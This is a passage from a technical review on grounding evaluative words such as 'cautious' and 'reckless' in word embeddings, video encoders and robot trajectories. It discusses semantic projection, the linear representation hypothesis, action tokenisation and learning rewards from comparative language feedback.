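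Grand and colleagues also checked whether the good results depended on a few extreme items, such as whales and mice. When they removed the ten most extreme items from each of the 32 combinations with significant results, the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, and the human ratings became somewhat less reliable. Moderate cases are therefore harder to rank, which matters for behaviour because most driving is neither very cautious nor very aggressive.

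An earlier version of the study, *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018), measured how much the choice of opposites matters in a real embedding. Each feature had nine differences, and the cosine similarity between one of them and the mean of the other eight averaged 0.533, an angle of about 58 degrees. Between different features, the average was 0.095. The nine differences therefore point in only loosely similar directions, so a single pair of opposites gives a poor estimate of the direction they share.

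Newer models give results in a similar range. Kozlowski and colleagues projected 301 words onto 28 scales, including "kind–cruel" and "foolish–wise", and compared the projections with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. Correlations for the Gemma 3 models ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed similar but somewhat weaker correlations. The vectors came from the table where each model looks up its input words before processing any context, so these figures do not reflect everything the models can represent.

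Scales such as "kind–cruel" are evaluative, so this evidence is more relevant to "cautious" than evidence about size or wetness would be. But people in the survey rated single words, not actions. Grand and colleagues also tested only nouns and names, and left projecting verbs onto adverb scales to future work.

### Directions fitted to ratings

A direction can also come from labelled examples, through a probe. If the labels are yes or no, the usual probe is a logistic classifier, whose weights form the direction. If they are ratings, the probe is a form of regression. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, look for the direction f that minimises

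J_f = Σ_i (t(w_i) · f − c·y_i − b)²

where y_i is the average human rating of word w_i, and c and b are constants that adjust the scale. They used the ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected, and tested each direction on words left out of the fitting.

Fitting to ratings alone worked badly. With GloVe vectors, it put 54% of word pairs in the right order, compared with 64% for averaged opposites. It overfits because most categories have only about 50 words, while each vector has 300 numbers. Even shuffling the ratings among the words gave a perfect fit every time.

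Combining the two sources worked much better. Erk and Apidianaki added a penalty for moving away from the direction given by the opposites, and treated the opposites as words with extreme ratings. The combined method ordered 80% of pairs correctly with GloVe and 71% with BERT, a language model that computes a word's vector from its sentence. The gain was 27.3 percentage points in the 20% of combinations where opposites alone had done worst, and 1.7 points in the 20% where they had done best. Using both sources mostly brought no clear gain in ranking words by formality and complexity, where opposites alone already did well.

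The weak cases included speed, which is relevant to driving. A direction built from opposites alone put only 46% of pairs of sports in the correct order by speed, slightly worse than guessing, while the combined method got 78% right. So a few dozen human ratings may be worth collecting even when a direction comes mainly from words.

### What the linear representation hypothesis promises

Subtracting word vectors makes sense only if a concept has a consistent direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three versions of this idea and proves that they are connected: the differences between matched words point the same way, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change the concept without changing other concepts.

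The link between word differences and probes takes only a few steps. A language model represents the text so far by a vector λ, and each possible next word y by an output vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Therefore

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the differences for "queen–king", "woman–man" and all similar pairs are positive multiples of one direction, then projecting λ onto that direction gives the log odds of the female word over the male one, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Using word pairs also avoids a fault of trained probes, which can also pick up correlated concepts. For example, if most French texts in the training data were about men, a probe for French could partly learn to detect men.

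Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Most were grammatical forms or translations, but one was "small–big". For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the differences within pairs lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than random differences did.

The theory covers concepts with two values, which limits its use for gradable words. For "careful" and "careless", the formula gives the log odds that the model will output the first word rather than the second. Suppose the model gives "careful" a probability of 90% after one description of a driver and 99% after another. The log odds rise from 2.2 to 4.6, but the second driver may be no more careful than the first, because the second description may just be more explicit. The theory also does not supply a threshold or comparison class for "careful".

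*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives its explicit definition for two-valued attributes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, does cite evidence of linear representations for graded quantities, namely positions in space and time. Researchers can fit a direction to those positions because they have agreed values, which caution lacks.

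Another weakness of projections is that training does not fix the geometry they depend on. If we double the first number in every output vector and halve the first number in every context vector, the model's predictions stay the same. But in the small example, "cautious" minus "reckless" becomes (2, 2, 2), the learner moves to (6, 0, 0) and the chauffeur stays at (0, 2, 1). The projections are now about 3.5 for the learner and 1.7 for the chauffeur, so the learner scores as more cautious than the chauffeur even when the opposite is "reckless". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent.

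Park and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by choosing a geometry in which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They estimate this geometry from how output vectors vary across the vocabulary. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this geometry produces right angles almost everywhere, even where they should not appear. Kozlowski and colleagues applied the same kind of transformation, called whitening, and found that it lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. On this evidence, the untransformed vectors are better for predicting how people use evaluative words.

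### Close opposites and mixed senses

Opposites tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ in one word. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) cites a definition of opposites as words that share all relevant properties except one.

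This similarity is partly useful, because subtraction cancels whatever the two words share. But it also makes the difference smaller, so accidental features make up more of it. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 have a difference of length 1. If their similarity is 0.98, the difference has length 0.2, and a stray component of 0.1 is half that length. Bux and colleagues excluded pairs such as "comfortable–uncomfortable" because their vectors were almost identical. "Cautious–incautious" would probably be a poor choice for the same reason.

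Newer language models still do not reliably place opposites far apart. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) tested whether vectors turn by a large angle when words in a sentence are replaced with their opposites or negated. None of the tested models, which included LLaMA 2, clearly did this. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) compared the vectors of isolated words in the language model Pythia. Pairs of synonyms and pairs of opposites differed modestly in similarity at the input, and this difference disappeared in the later layers tested. Both papers measured overall similarity, so a usable direction can still exist, but distance alone will not identify a word's opposite.

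Words with several senses pose a different problem. An aggressive tumour grows fast, an aggressive investor accepts large risks, and an aggressive driver tailgates. An embedding with one vector per word combines these senses. Erk and Apidianaki found that the direction for size greatly overestimated the size of "mammoth" among the animals, perhaps because "mammoth" is also an adjective meaning huge. Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, in *The Importance of Context in the Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, report that embeddings fail to account for human judgements of opposites and of words with several senses. They suggest that people judge similarity in context, which the embeddings leave out.

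The category of object also affects how well a direction works. In the audit by Bux and colleagues, agreement between models on "luxurious–cheap" was 0.47 for jars but only 0.10 for bookshelves. Agreement averaged 0.35 in the category a direction was chosen for and 0.28 in other categories. One of the pairs for cars was "aggressive–friendly", which described the shape of a stationary car. A model's aggression scores for driving videos could therefore depend partly on how the car looks. Including "driving" in the phrase should help, but a reliable check would compare scores for the same manoeuvre in different cars.

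### Approval and frequency

The approval or disapproval in evaluative words also affects their directions. Kozlowski and colleagues looked for the main patterns among their 28 scales. In the Gemma models, as in the human survey, the strongest pattern was good versus bad. Three patterns accounted for 40% to 55% of the variation between scales. If the scales were independent, three patterns would account for about 11%.

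The researchers also tested how shifting a word's vector along one scale affected the models' choices between opposites from another scale. For example, shifting "winter" towards "beautiful" also made "kind" a more likely answer. This side effect grew with the cosine similarity between the two scales, and averaged 10 percentage points for the most similar scales in the smallest model.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it out, which helps explain how such leakage arises. Suppose a model represents "careful" by (1, 0) and "good" by (1, 1). Something good but not careful has a projection of 1 onto the "careful" vector, the same as something careful. Reading out "careful" with (1, −1) instead gives 0 for the good thing and 1 for the careful one.

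A direction from "cautious" minus "reckless" may therefore rank a nurse above a burglar because people approve of nurses, even though a burglar may be extremely cautious. Adding pairs in which people approve less of the cautious word, such as "timid" minus "brave", might help. Removing approval completely would lose part of how people use these words. The scales were even more strongly correlated in the human survey than in the models.

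Word frequency can also affect the ranking. Erk and Apidianaki ranked words by frequency alone and ordered 58% of pairs correctly for object properties, 65% for complexity and 63% for formality. For object properties, directions from opposites reached 64% with GloVe but only 57% with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Park and colleagues also found a direction for frequency in LLaMA-2, using pairs such as "bad" and "terrible". The difference between the embeddings of a common word such as "careful" and a rare one such as "foolhardy" therefore probably reflects frequency as well as meaning.

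The audit by Bux and colleagues suggests a control for all such leaks. Random directions produced no agreement between models (−0.003), but adjective pairs irrelevant to the objects produced agreement of 0.14, which must come from something other than the intended meaning. A direction for "cautious" should therefore outperform directions from unrelated adjectives, which is a harder test than outperforming random ones.

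### Negation in image-text models

Subtracting "not cautious" from "cautious" is a risky way to avoid choosing an opposite when using image-text models such as CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) tested such models with four-option multiple-choice questions. Most scored at or just above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best result was 39%. The newer models SigLIP and AIMV2 did no better.

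Training data is one likely cause. According to *Not Just What's There* (2026), at most 0.7% of the captions used to train such models contain a negation. *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that captions with negations in CLIP's training data often do not match their images.

Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, confirm that CLIP-type models still typically fail at queries such as "a plain blue shirt with no logos". But they found evidence of a direction for negation inside CLIP, and steering along it improved the model's response to negation without further training. They also note that multimodal language models, which take images as input and answer in text, are typically very good at simple yes-or-no questions about images. The failure therefore applies to CLIP-type models, which researchers often use to compare text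 with images or video. With CLIP-type models, "reckless" is a safer opposite of "cautious" than "not cautious" is.

### Agreement with what people say

People in these studies rated words and the things they name. A direction that accurately predicts their ratings captures common opinion, including stereotypes. Grand and colleagues got their best result for the gender of first names. They also point out that the knowledge in a word embedding is detached from perception and movement.

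A text embedding might rank "learner" as more cautious than "racing driver" because people write about them that way. It would give the same ranking even if real learners drove more recklessly, as long as the writing stayed the same. Detecting the mismatch would require recordings of their driving, and each recording would need its own vector so that it could be compared with the direction for "cautious".

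## Turning a trajectory into a vector that keeps its manner

If φ(τ), the vector made from a recorded drive, leaves out a pause or a burst of speed, no direction in the vector space can recover it. Researchers can build the vector from hand-defined measures or train a network, called an encoder, to compute it from a sequence of positions and movements, from single images or from video.

*Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm's movements with about 63 hand-made measures, including path length, peak speed, jerk, the time at which the gripper first closes and the arm's speed while the gripper is closed. For each verb in the robot's instructions, the researchers looked for the measures on which that verb's episodes differed most from the rest. "Sweep" episodes stood out for long, sustained motion with the gripper closed, and "reach" episodes for a nearly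 straight path with no return.

Such measures are easy to interpret, because a direction in their space is a list of weights, one for each measure. But they capture only what someone thought to measure. Mean speed, for example, doesn't show whether an arm slowed down just before it touched a glass or long before. A learned encoder can pick up such patterns without anyone naming them, though the numbers in its vectors have no obvious meaning.

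### Single frames and averages over time

A single image cannot show speed directly, because speed is a change of position over time. Motion blur can hint at it, but an arm paused above a cup looks the same in a still as one passing slowly over it. Rewards that score one image at a time have the same limitation.

Averaging the embeddings of many frames discards their order, so a film of a door opening has the same vector as that film played backwards. Bagad and Zisserman (2025), in *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval*, tested whether embeddings could rank videos of an action above videos of its opposite, such as opening and closing. Averaged embeddings from CLIP, an image-text model, scored between 48.4% and 52.0% on three datasets, where chance is 50%.

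Even an encoder that accounts for order can miss speed. Suppose an arm carries a cup along the same path at a steady pace, once in four seconds and once in eight. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from each film show the arm in the same 16 positions, so the encoder also needs the time between frames. The true time may be unknown for internet video, because people upload slow-motion and sped-up clips. For *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026), people adjusted the playback rate of such clips until the motion looked natural, which took about 40 seconds per video.

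Averaging also hides brief events. Suppose one driver's sideways acceleration is 0.2 m/s² for 59 seconds and 6 m/s² for one second, during a swerve, while another's is 0.3 m/s² for the full minute. Both average about 0.3 m/s², so a vector of averages makes the two drives look alike, even though the swerve may be enough to make the first "reckless". The maximum separates them, at 6 against 0.3 m/s², but a single faulty sensor reading could produce the same maximum.

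A learned encoder can instead give each moment its own weight. *Action Modifiers* (Doughty, Laptev and colleagues, 2019) tested this on narrated how-to videos. The model chose between an adverb and its opposite, such as "quickly" and "slowly", for an action the narrator had named. When it gave equal weight to each of the 20 seconds around the narration, it chose correctly 71.6% of the time, little better than with a single second (70.5%). When it weighted each second by its relevance to the action, it reached 80.8%. The method has to be told which action to look for, and a recorded drive has no such cue to show where a reckless moment might be.

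### Speed as a direction in video encoders

An encoder that processes several frames together can represent change itself. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, compared two encoders. SigLIP learned from images with captions and embeds each frame separately. V-JEPA learned from video without captions, by predicting hidden parts of it. The researchers changed the speed of 1,200 clips and measured how each clip's vectors moved. If d is that movement, with its sign chosen so that it always runs from slow to fast, its consistency across clips is

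κ = ‖mean of d‖² / mean of ‖d‖²

κ is 1 if every clip moves by the same vector and about 0.001 if the movements are random. For speed, κ was 0.0016 in SigLIP, 0.080 in the smaller of two V-JEPA models and 0.167 in the larger. V-JEPA therefore has something like the shared direction that the hypothesis requires, though even in the larger model about five-sixths of the change, measured by squared length, differed from clip to clip. The change also overlapped considerably with directions for scene content, so a speed score could partly reflect that content.

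A classifier given the order of the frames could identify speed correctly from SigLIP's output 73.5% of the time, against 81% to 85% for V-JEPA. It had to compare frames to do this, because there was no common direction to project onto.

A model can also have this information and fail to use it, like the robot policies that ignored a changed object name. A linear classifier on V-JEPA's output correctly answered 86.7% of questions about relative speed with three possible answers. A language model connected to the same encoder, and trained on ordinary captions and questions, answered at chance (33.7%). Its accuracy rose to 92.8% when Kim and colleagues added training questions whose answers depended on an edit to the footage, such as a change of speed. Removing eight speed directions from a fully trained model cut its accuracy on one set of speed questions from 98.9% to 65.7%. Removing random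 directions that carried as much of the signal left accuracy at 97.2%, so the model was using the speed directions to answer.

General-purpose models have had similar trouble with manner. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on pairs of videos that show the same things but differ in how events unfold, such as whether someone acts gently or forcefully. A model passes a pair only if it answers two questions correctly about both videos, and guessing would pass 6.3% of pairs. On questions about manner, speed and similar attributes, Gemini 3 Pro passed 37.3% of pairs and GPT-5 passed 32.4%. People passed 98.2% of pairs across the whole test. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may score differently. The models received one frame per second, so they could miss a half-second pause, but giving them more frames did not fix the problem.

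*RiskCueBench* (2026) is closer to judgements of recklessness. It tested how well models assess risk in videos of events such as car crashes. Shuffling or reversing the frames lowered their scores by only 1% to 3%, so the models were apparently judging risk from individual frames. Such a model might give a high "reckless" score because the road is crowded and miss how the car moves along it.

### Verbs in the paths of objects

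In *Do Trajectories Encode Verb Meaning?*, Ebert, Sun and Pavlick (2022) represented motion without images. They simulated an agent that picked up, pushed, hit and threw objects with random weight, friction and bounciness. Each 1.5-second clip was a table of 90 frames, with ten numbers per frame for the object's position and rotation and the position of the agent's hand. For each of 24 verbs, people watched 100 clips and answered questions such as "Does the object bounce?" Five people judged each clip, and the majority answer became the label.

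The simplest method, which fitted one direction per verb to the raw numbers, reached a mean average precision of 65.3%. This score is high when clips that fit a verb rank above clips that don't. Random guessing scored 41.4%, and a larger network trained on the labels scored 72.2%.

Training a network without words helped more. Ebert and colleagues trained one on 400,000 unlabelled simulated sessions to predict the next second of motion from the previous 1.5 seconds. Fitting one direction per verb to this network's output gave a score of 76.3%, and adjusting the network as well raised it to 77.4%. The network probably had to represent how an object was moving, which many of the verbs also describe, in order to predict where the object would go next.

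The raw numbers were enough for "fall" and "pick up", perhaps because both involve an obvious change in height. "Slide", "roll", "throw", "toss" and "turn" improved substantially with pretraining. Rolling and sliding objects can follow the same path but differ in how they rotate. "Drop" remained difficult even though people agreed on when it applied and the data included the hand. Carefulness may be more like "drop" than "fall", since it also depends on how the agent handles the object.

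### What motion adds to the outcome

In real robot data, a verb may describe the movement, its outcome or both. Li, Jangir and colleagues measured how much each contributes in 27,271 episodes from BridgeV2, a dataset in which people steered a robot arm by remote control and described the task in their own words. They took the main verb of each instruction, which gave 17 verbs. They represented the movement by the commands that moved and rotated the arm and opened or closed its gripper, and the outcome by the first and last camera images.

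They measured the contributions as mutual information, which is how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb Y before seeing the motion X, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With four equally likely verbs, the uncertainty is 2 bits. If the motion always rules out two of them, 1 bit remains, so the motion carries 1 bit of information about the verb.

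In the robot data, the uncertainty about the verb was 2.717 bits before seeing anything. Classifiers extracted the following amounts:

| What the classifier saw | Information about the verb (bits) |
|---|---|
| Motion | 1.260 |
| Outcome | 1.483 |
| Both | 1.542 |

Motion therefore adds 0.059 bits beyond the outcome, and the outcome adds 0.282 bits beyond motion. Either one alone provides the remaining 1.201 bits. These are estimates, and a better classifier might extract more from the motion.

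"Move" and "put" account for about two-thirds of the 0.059 bits that motion added. Li, Jangir and colleagues attribute this to final scenes that look similar after different movements, but the two verbs also make up 65% of the episodes, so we would expect about that share from their frequency alone. Motion added nothing for "fold", because a folded cloth is easy to recognise in the last image.

The balance would probably be different for "gently". A glass set down gently can end up in the same place as one set down hard, so the difference would have to be in the motion. The study could not measure this because it kept only the main verb of each instruction.

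### What compression removes

Many vision-language-action models convert movements into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, so they can predict movements the way they predict words. Li, Jangir and colleagues tested three converters. Bin rounds each number in a movement separately. FAST represents a movement by its frequencies and compresses the result. A VQ-VAE learns a codebook of short movements from which it can approximately rebuild the original.

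Bin, FAST and VQ-VAE tokens all lost information about the verb, and stronger compression generally lost more. A classifier that identified the verb scored 53.0 out of 100 with the original motion, 43.1 with Bin tokens, and 34.8 with both FAST and VQ-VAE tokens in typical settings. These macro-F1 scores give rare verbs the same weight as common ones.

These converters are designed to keep numerical error small, but even a small error can greatly affect whether a word still fits the motion. The "hesitant" arm in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* paused five times on its way to the target. Smoothing out such pauses would barely change the path but could remove much of the hesitation.

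The researchers' own converter, SALT, is a VQ-VAE that also learns from language. During training, a language model whose weights stay fixed receives the codes for a whole episode in place of words, and has to produce the episode's instruction. Its errors change the encoder and codebook, so movements with similar descriptions tend to get similar codes. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_recon + L_VQ + λ L_align

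The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the movement, the second keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook, and the third, weighted by the constant λ, penalises errors in the instruction. After this stage the researchers discard the language model and train the robot policy as usual.

The policy succeeded in 71.9% of 96 simulated trials with SALT, 42.7% with a VQ-VAE of the same design, and 31.2% with FAST. Some SALT codes also became specific to one verb. One occurred almost only in "flip" episodes, and a code for "turn" also covered "lever vertical to front", an instruction for the same movement in different words.

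It is less clear that better verb information caused the higher success rate. SALT's tokens scored 39.1 for identifying verbs, only slightly above the matched VQ-VAE's 37.3, and Li, Jangir and colleagues say they have not established a causal mechanism. In all four test tasks, the robot had to put or stack an object somewhere, so the tasks involved few different verbs and required no particular manner.

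Learning from instructions may not help with manner unless the instructions mention it. If the people steering the arm rarely wrote "gently", the instructions would have done little to make the codes distinguish gentle movements from rough ones. SALT also rebuilt movements slightly less accurately than the VQ-VAE did, with an error of 0.088 against 0.080.

### Manner verbs and result verbs

Linguists distinguish manner verbs, which describe how someone acts, from result verbs such as "open" and "slice", which describe the change an action causes. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model learns both types from still images taken before and after an action. The basic model learned to predict a sentence about the action from the two images. Other versions also learned to predict one image from the other and the sentence, which the researchers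 call simulation. They expected simulation to help mainly with result verbs, because two stills show a change of state but not the motion.

Learning speed matched this expectation. The three versions that spent half of their training on simulation reached the learning point for result verbs in roughly 19% to 29% fewer training steps. For manner verbs, the learning point moved by less than 5% in either direction.

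By the end of training, however, simulation had improved predictions of both types by similar amounts. In the best version, the model's uncertainty about the correct verb fell by 0.58 bits for manner verbs and 0.63 bits for result verbs. One reason may be that a still image is often enough to identify a manner verb. "Pet" counts as a manner verb, and a picture of a hand on a dog's back suggests it without any motion, though the picture would not show whether the petting was gentle.

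### Adverbs in video

Adverbs are closer to evaluative adjectives than verbs are, since "cautiously" describes an action in much the same way as "cautious" describes an agent. Doughty and colleagues treated each adverb as a change to the vector of an action, so that a video of quick rolling should lie near "roll" after "quickly" has changed it. If "quickly" were a single direction, adding the same vector b to every action vector z would be enough:

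z → z + b

With a learned vector of this kind, the model chose the correct adverb 74.9% of the time. Multiplying z by a matrix W instead raised this to 80.8%. The matrix moves each action by Wz − z, which depends on the action. This comparison covered only six adverbs and 349 test examples, so the gap is about 20 examples. It still suggests that one direction per manner word may be too simple, because stirring quickly and chopping quickly look different.

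Later work made the tests more demanding. *How Do You Do It?* (2022) added a test of choosing between an adverb and its opposite, because several adverbs can apply to one action. According to *Learning Action Changes by Measuring Verb-Adverb Textual Relationships* (2023), adverbs in existing datasets often do not modify the action itself. The paper introduced more than 7,000 cooking videos, covering ten adverbs and 48 actions, in which the manner makes a considerable difference. *Video-adverb retrieval with compositional adverb-action embeddings* (2023) added tests on adverb-action combinations absent from training, a form of transfer.

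Bagad and Zisserman improved on earlier results without training on video. They fine-tuned a model that accepts both video and text on 20,000 sets of sentences, some of which contrasted opposites such as "opens the tool box" and "closes the tool box". Its accuracy in choosing between an adverb and its opposite to describe a video rose from 57.4% to 74.8% on one dataset and from 56.6% to 76.8% on another. The best earlier methods they compared had reached 67.5% and 70.5%. Learning to tell opposite sentences apart therefore helped the model tell videos apart.

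### From verbs to evaluative words

The failures apply directly to evaluative words, because no direction can separate a cautious drive from a reckless one if the encoder gives both the same vector. The successes are harder to apply, because a vector that distinguishes rolling from sliding may still lack the information people need to judge recklessness.

Evaluative words depend partly on the reason for a movement, as with the ambulance driver. The ten numbers per frame used by Ebert and colleagues would not capture a child running into the road, so an encoder for "reckless" has to represent the surroundings too. But an encoder can also learn shortcuts from the surroundings, as with the DriveDNA video model, which probably recognised drivers by where they drove.

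None of these studies reports separate results for "cautious" or "reckless". A direct test would need many recordings of one task with the same outcome, and people's ratings of how cautiously the agent acted in each. Researchers could then check which encoders keep the differences that people notice. The consistency measure κ would show whether caution has a shared direction, as speed does in V-JEPA, but it requires pairs of clips that differ only in caution. Changing the playback rate produces clips that differ only in speed, but no equally simple edit makes a recorded drive more cautious.

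## Learning to match comparative words with differences between trajectories

People can compare two recorded drives even when nobody can edit one of them to change only its caution. A comparison is also easier to ground than an absolute label, because "more cautious than that drive" has an explicit standard and doesn't rely on an unstated comparison class. If both drives follow the same road in similar traffic, people can judge which is more cautious without deciding how cautious drivers usually are there, or how cautious a drive must be to count as "cautious".

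Comparisons also make the encoder's task easier. Subtracting one trajectory's vector from another's removes much of what they share, as it does with opposed words. If both trajectories come from the same scene, the result should mostly reflect the difference in manner.

Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, used differences between trajectories to ground phrases like "move faster". Robot researchers often ask people which of two trajectories they prefer, but each answer gives at most one bit of information and doesn't show why they chose it. A phrase gives more information; if a user is equally likely to say "faster", "slower", "higher", "lower", "closer" or "farther", the answer carries about 2.6 bits (log₂ 6).

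### Phrases and differences in one space

Each training example consists of two trajectories, τ_A and τ_B, and a phrase l that describes how τ_B differs from τ_A. "Move faster" is therefore the right label whenever the robot moves faster in τ_B than in τ_A, even if every user would prefer it to move slowly.

A neural network turns the trajectories into vectors φ_A and φ_B, and the language model T5 turns the phrase into a vector ψ_l. Training minimises

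L = −log sigmoid(ψ_l · (φ_B − φ_A))

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose φ_A is (0.2, 0.1), φ_B is (0.7, 0.3) and the vector for "move faster" is (0.8, 0.6). The difference is (0.5, 0.2), its product with the phrase vector is 0.52, and the loss is 0.47. If the two trajectories changed places, the product would be −0.52 and the loss 0.99. Training therefore moves the faster trajectory further along the phrase's direction and turns that direction towards the difference.

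A second term penalises trajectory vectors longer than 1 and keeps phrase vectors close to length 1. Without it, the networks could reduce the loss just by making all the vectors longer.

This method is closely related to the projection in the hypothesis. Because ψ_l · (φ_B − φ_A) equals ψ_l · φ_B − ψ_l · φ_A, each trajectory has its own score for each phrase. Training pushes the score of τ_B above the score of τ_A, so a direction learned only from comparisons can rank individual trajectories.

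Yang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated settings. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifted a cube near a bottle, and in Meta-World, another arm pressed a button. On trajectories and phrases left out of training, the product had the correct sign in 84.9% of cases in Robosuite and 82.9% in Meta-World, where guessing would give about 50%. When the researchers trained only the trajectory encoder and left T5 unchanged, accuracy was 76.3% and 73.4%. The phrase vectors T5 had learned from text were therefore useful, but adjusting them to movement data improved accuracy.

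The accuracy figures depend only on the sign of the product, so a model could do well even if it gave a barely faster arm and a much faster arm the same score for "faster". The figures also don't show whether adding the phrase vector to φ_A gives the vector of a realistic trajectory.

### Using the phrase to improve behaviour

The simplest use of the shared space is to search for a better trajectory. After watching trajectory τ₀, the user gives a phrase, and the system chooses the trajectory τ′ from a fixed set that maximises

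ψ_l · (φ′ − φ₀) / (‖φ′‖ ‖φ₀‖)

In simulations of 15 rounds, the trajectories improved but did not reach the best available reward. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, describes these steps as "memoryless" because each round ignores the earlier ones. The robot can therefore get stuck in a loop between good trajectories without finding the best one.

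The formula may explain how this can happen. If all trajectory vectors have the same length, the starting trajectory has no effect on which candidate wins. Each word then always selects the trajectory with the highest score for that word. A user who wants a medium speed could go back and forth between the top trajectory for "faster" and the top one for "slower". Vectors of different lengths would change the choice, but the formula would still not limit the size of the step.

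The second use is to learn what the user wants. Yang and colleagues treat φ_A + ψ_l as the vector of an imagined, improved trajectory, and train a reward model r to prefer it to the original:

P(improved preferred) = exp r(φ_A + ψ_l) / (exp r(φ_A + ψ_l) + exp r(φ_A))

If r is 1 for the improved trajectory and 0 for the original, this probability is about 0.73. Training also uses the phrases the user did not choose. Someone who says "move farther from the stove" could have said "move slower", so the reward model learns to score the first imagined change higher than the second. In the simulations, this method needed fewer answers to learn preferences than choosing between pairs did.

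If r were a weighted sum of the vector's entries, adding ψ_l would change the reward by the same amount from every starting point, so a user who said "faster" to a slow arm and "slower" to a fast one would appear to contradict themselves. Yang and colleagues use a neural network for r, which can give the highest reward to a medium speed. But their simulated users had rewards that were weighted sums of measures such as speed and height, so none of them preferred a medium speed for its own sake.

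Ten people then tried the method on a real robot arm, which had to take a spoon from a hook above a stove without passing over a pan. In separate conditions, each person gave 20 phrases and chose between two trajectories 20 times. Survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for phrases, and each phrase took 11.3% less time than a choice, even though people had to type the phrases. Nine people found phrases time-efficient, compared with one for choices, but eight found choices convenient, compared with six for phrases.

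This study's evidence is encouraging but limited. With phrases, users' ratings of the robot's best trajectory dropped between the fifth and tenth answers, which the researchers think may be due to the small number of participants. Hirota and colleagues later had the system select the next trajectory to show based on how informative the user's answer was expected to be. Another ten people gave this version survey scores 8.31% higher on average than a version that selected trajectories at random.

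### The measures behind the phrases

Yang and colleagues based their phrases on measures they had chosen in advance. In Robosuite these were the arm's height and speed, its distance from the cube and from the bottle, and how well it lifted the cube. The researchers wrote phrases for an increase or decrease in each measure, and GPT-3.5 added paraphrases. "Move faster" was correct by construction whenever speed increased. The encoder had to recover these measures from camera images and the robot's own sensor readings, which is an achievement. But the test accuracy doesn't show whether people would describe the same pairs of trajectories the same way.

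The closest phrases to an evaluation were "lift the cube better" and "move more sluggish", and none of the phrases was "more cautious". "Better" had a fixed definition, based on whether the arm raised the cube above a set height, or on its grip and its distance from the cube. "Sluggish" only meant lower speed, so training did not teach the model the disapproval the word usually carries.

Researchers could define "more cautious" in the same way, as slower and farther from the pan. But high test accuracy would then show only that the encoder had learned this definition. The informative pairs are those where the two measures conflict, such as one arm moving slowly over the pan and another moving quickly around it. People would have to label these pairs, which the method allows because it needs only pairs of trajectories with phrases, not the measures.

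Users might also say "be careful around the stove" without specifying what to measure. Language models can help interpret such requests. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model uses people's corrections to edit the list of features on which a robot's reward depends. It can add a missing feature, make a specific one more general or remove an irrelevant one. This approach could add "distance to the stove" as a feature if the list lacks it, although someone would still have to check that the new feature matches what the user meant.

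### Adverbs as adjustments to a skill

In the shared space, a phrase has the same vector whatever the robot is doing. Spiegel and Konidaris (2021), in *Guided Policy Search for Parameterized Skills using Adverbs*, let its effect depend on the current behaviour. Their robot has a skill, such as throwing a ball, with a few adjustable settings x. After each attempt, it receives an adverb phrase l as criticism and updates its settings:

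x_new = x + Λ(l, x)

The function Λ, called an adverb-skill grounding, takes both the phrase and the current settings as input, so the same adverb can cause a large change from one starting point and a small or even opposite change from another.

To learn Λ, the researchers ran the skill with many pairs of random settings and labelled the difference between each pair of results with an adverb phrase. They then fitted a model that predicts the change in settings from the phrase and the first setting. They needed only 30 labelled pairs for throwing a ball at a wall and 50 for a simulated arm that hits a puck towards a target.

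So little data was enough partly because the researchers built the word vectors by hand, with one axis for each pair of opposites. The model therefore did not have to learn that "higher" and "lower" are opposites. The ball task had the axes faster–slower and higher–lower, and the puck task had higher–lower and left–right. "A little" counts as 1 and "much" as 3. For example, in a task with the axes higher–lower and right–left, "a little higher and much more to the left" becomes (1, −3) before rescaling.

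With adverbs, the robot needed an average of 2.1 attempts to get close enough to the ball target and 3.6 for the puck. A search method that relied on a numerical reward needed 34.1 for the ball and 16.3 for the puck. Much of this gap arises because a reward only scores an attempt, while a phrase such as "much lower and to the right" also gives a direction and a rough distance. The search method also needed ten rewards before each update in the ball task and five in the puck task.

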